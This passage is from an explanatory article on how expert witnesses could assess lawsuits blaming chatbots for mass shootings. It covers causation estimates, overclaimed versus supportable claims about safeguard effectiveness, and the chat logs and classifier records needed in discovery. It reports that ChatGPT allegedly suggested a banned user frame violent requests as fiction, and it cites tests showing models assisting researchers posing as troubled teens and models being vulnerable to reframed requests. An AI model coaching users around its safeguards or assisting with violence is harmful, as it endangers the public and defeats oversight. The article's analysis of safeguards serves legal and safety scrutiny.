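OpenAI's strongest evidence is the user's second account. She knew the company had banned her and came back anyway, which makes it hard to portray her as an ordinary user. The plaintiffs' expert would answer that people who lose an account often open another, that OpenAI had systems meant to catch this, and that ChatGPT reportedly suggested presenting violent content as fiction. If the logs confirm that exchange, a witness will find it very hard to blame the user for reframing her requests. But a fair expert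 would acknowledge that it wouldn't excuse how she returned.

A plaintiff's expert could cite Tech Against Terrorism's test to show that AI models are generally vulnerable to reframed requests, but would have to concede that the test's averages come mostly from open-weight models and aren't results for ChatGPT itself.

### Whether the chatbot made a difference

A moderation expert has the least to offer on causation. The expert can say whether a different safeguard would probably have refused a request or flagged an account. Moderation expertise doesn't cover whether the person would then have abandoned the attack, or whether police would have stopped it.

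Even a threat assessor would struggle to show that moderation would have prevented an attack. Software would have had to flag the user, a reviewer to refer the case, the police to act on it, and their action to stop the attack. If each step has an 80% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The attack would probably still have happened even though each step was likely to succeed, and civil plaintiffs generally have to prove that causation is more likely than not.

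The plaintiffs are in a better position with the first Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI's software had flagged it, and they claim the company should have referred it to the police, so only the last two steps are uncertain. With the same invented figures, the chance is 64%. The real figures depend on what the Canadian police would have done with the report, given what they already knew about Van Rootselaar. OpenAI cited the location of that evidence as a reason to move the case.

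In the Florida State University case, OpenAI will probably argue that Ikner could have found the same answers with a search engine. An expert could test this by giving a few people the same questions, a search engine and a time limit. If they found the shotgun answer within a minute, the defence would have good evidence that ChatGPT provided little uplift. The plaintiffs' lawyers would then point out that a search engine doesn't spend a year discussing a young man's despair with him, and the expert would have to admit that the experiment didn't cover that. The Chabba family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner as well as giving him information. Testing the claim of encouragement would require a psychologist and probably the whole chat history.

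### Six claims and how to support them

Lawyers can exaggerate in a complaint in ways that a witness can't. Doe's lawyers open theirs by alleging that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, 2026). If an expert repeated that under oath, OpenAI's lawyers could refute it with one example of the model refusing a request. The table lists six other claims, some of which would help plaintiffs and some the companies.

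| Overclaimed | Supportable |
|---|---|
| "The filters do not work." | At a setting that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3, a 2024 guard model, missed an average of 52% of harmful prompts across five public test sets. Those results date from 2026. |
| "ChatGPT helps attackers 61% of the time." | In late 2025, ChatGPT gave what CCDH counted as assistance in 61% of 72 scored replies to researchers posing as troubled 13-year-olds. |
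| "The safeguards are 99.5% effective." | In Anthropic's September 2026 tests with its claude.ai instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.53% of single harmful messages on many subjects. |
| "Nobody could have caught this user." | OpenAI caught Van Rootselaar's first account by June 2025. It says it missed the second until police named her. Public records don't show whether its stored data could have linked the two. |
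| "The information was public, so the chatbot made no difference." | People given the same questions found equivalent answers by web search in a stated time. The test didn't measure any effect of the chatbot's encouragement. |
| "A report to police would have prevented the attack." | A report would have told police that the user had described a mass shooting. What they would have done with it is a question for other witnesses. |

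The supportable version of the fifth claim requires an experiment that nobody appears to have run for these cases. The supportable versions of the other claims rely on existing evidence. They are less dramatic than the overstated versions, but an opposing lawyer would find it much harder to make the witness retract them.

### The records an expert would need

Most of the cross-examination questions above have answers in the companies' files. An expert on either side should ask for:

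- The complete chat logs for every account the person used, with times, uploaded files, saved memories, and any replies that the user discarded and regenerated.
- The exact version of the model that wrote each reply, with the hidden instructions in force that day. Companies replace models often, so the expert may need a court order to test an old one.
- The classifier scores that the company recorded at the time, and the version of each classifier. Scores from a later run are a poor substitute.
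- The thresholds on those dates, and what the system did with a message that crossed them.
- The reviewers' notes, the criteria they worked under, and any messages about whether to overrule them. In Doe, these could explain why OpenAI restored an account one day after upholding its closure.
- The data that might have connected a new account to a banned one.
- False alarm rates, including how many accounts received the same flag and what became of them.

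Companies will object that some of this would expose other users' conversations, but a copyright case suggests that courts may order disclosure anyway. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that in January Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs, including those that didn't contain the plaintiffs' work. Stein found that removing identifying details, limiting the sample and restricting who could see it protected users well enough. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the law professor Matthew Sag said he "absolutely" expects similar demands in suits over harmful chatbots.

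A sample of 20 million conversations could finally show what share of real requests for violence moderation misses, if such requests are common enough. If one conversation in 10,000 sought help with violence, the sample would contain about 2,000 of them. At one in a million, it would contain about 20, and the margin of error could exceed 20 percentage points. Nobody could read all 20 million, so the expert would have people label many of the high-scoring conversations and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent the full sample.

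The logs in the copyright case contain no names, which protects users but could make it impossible to tell which conversations came from the same person. An expert studying account monitoring would need the company to replace each account's name with a random code, so that one user's messages could be linked over a year.
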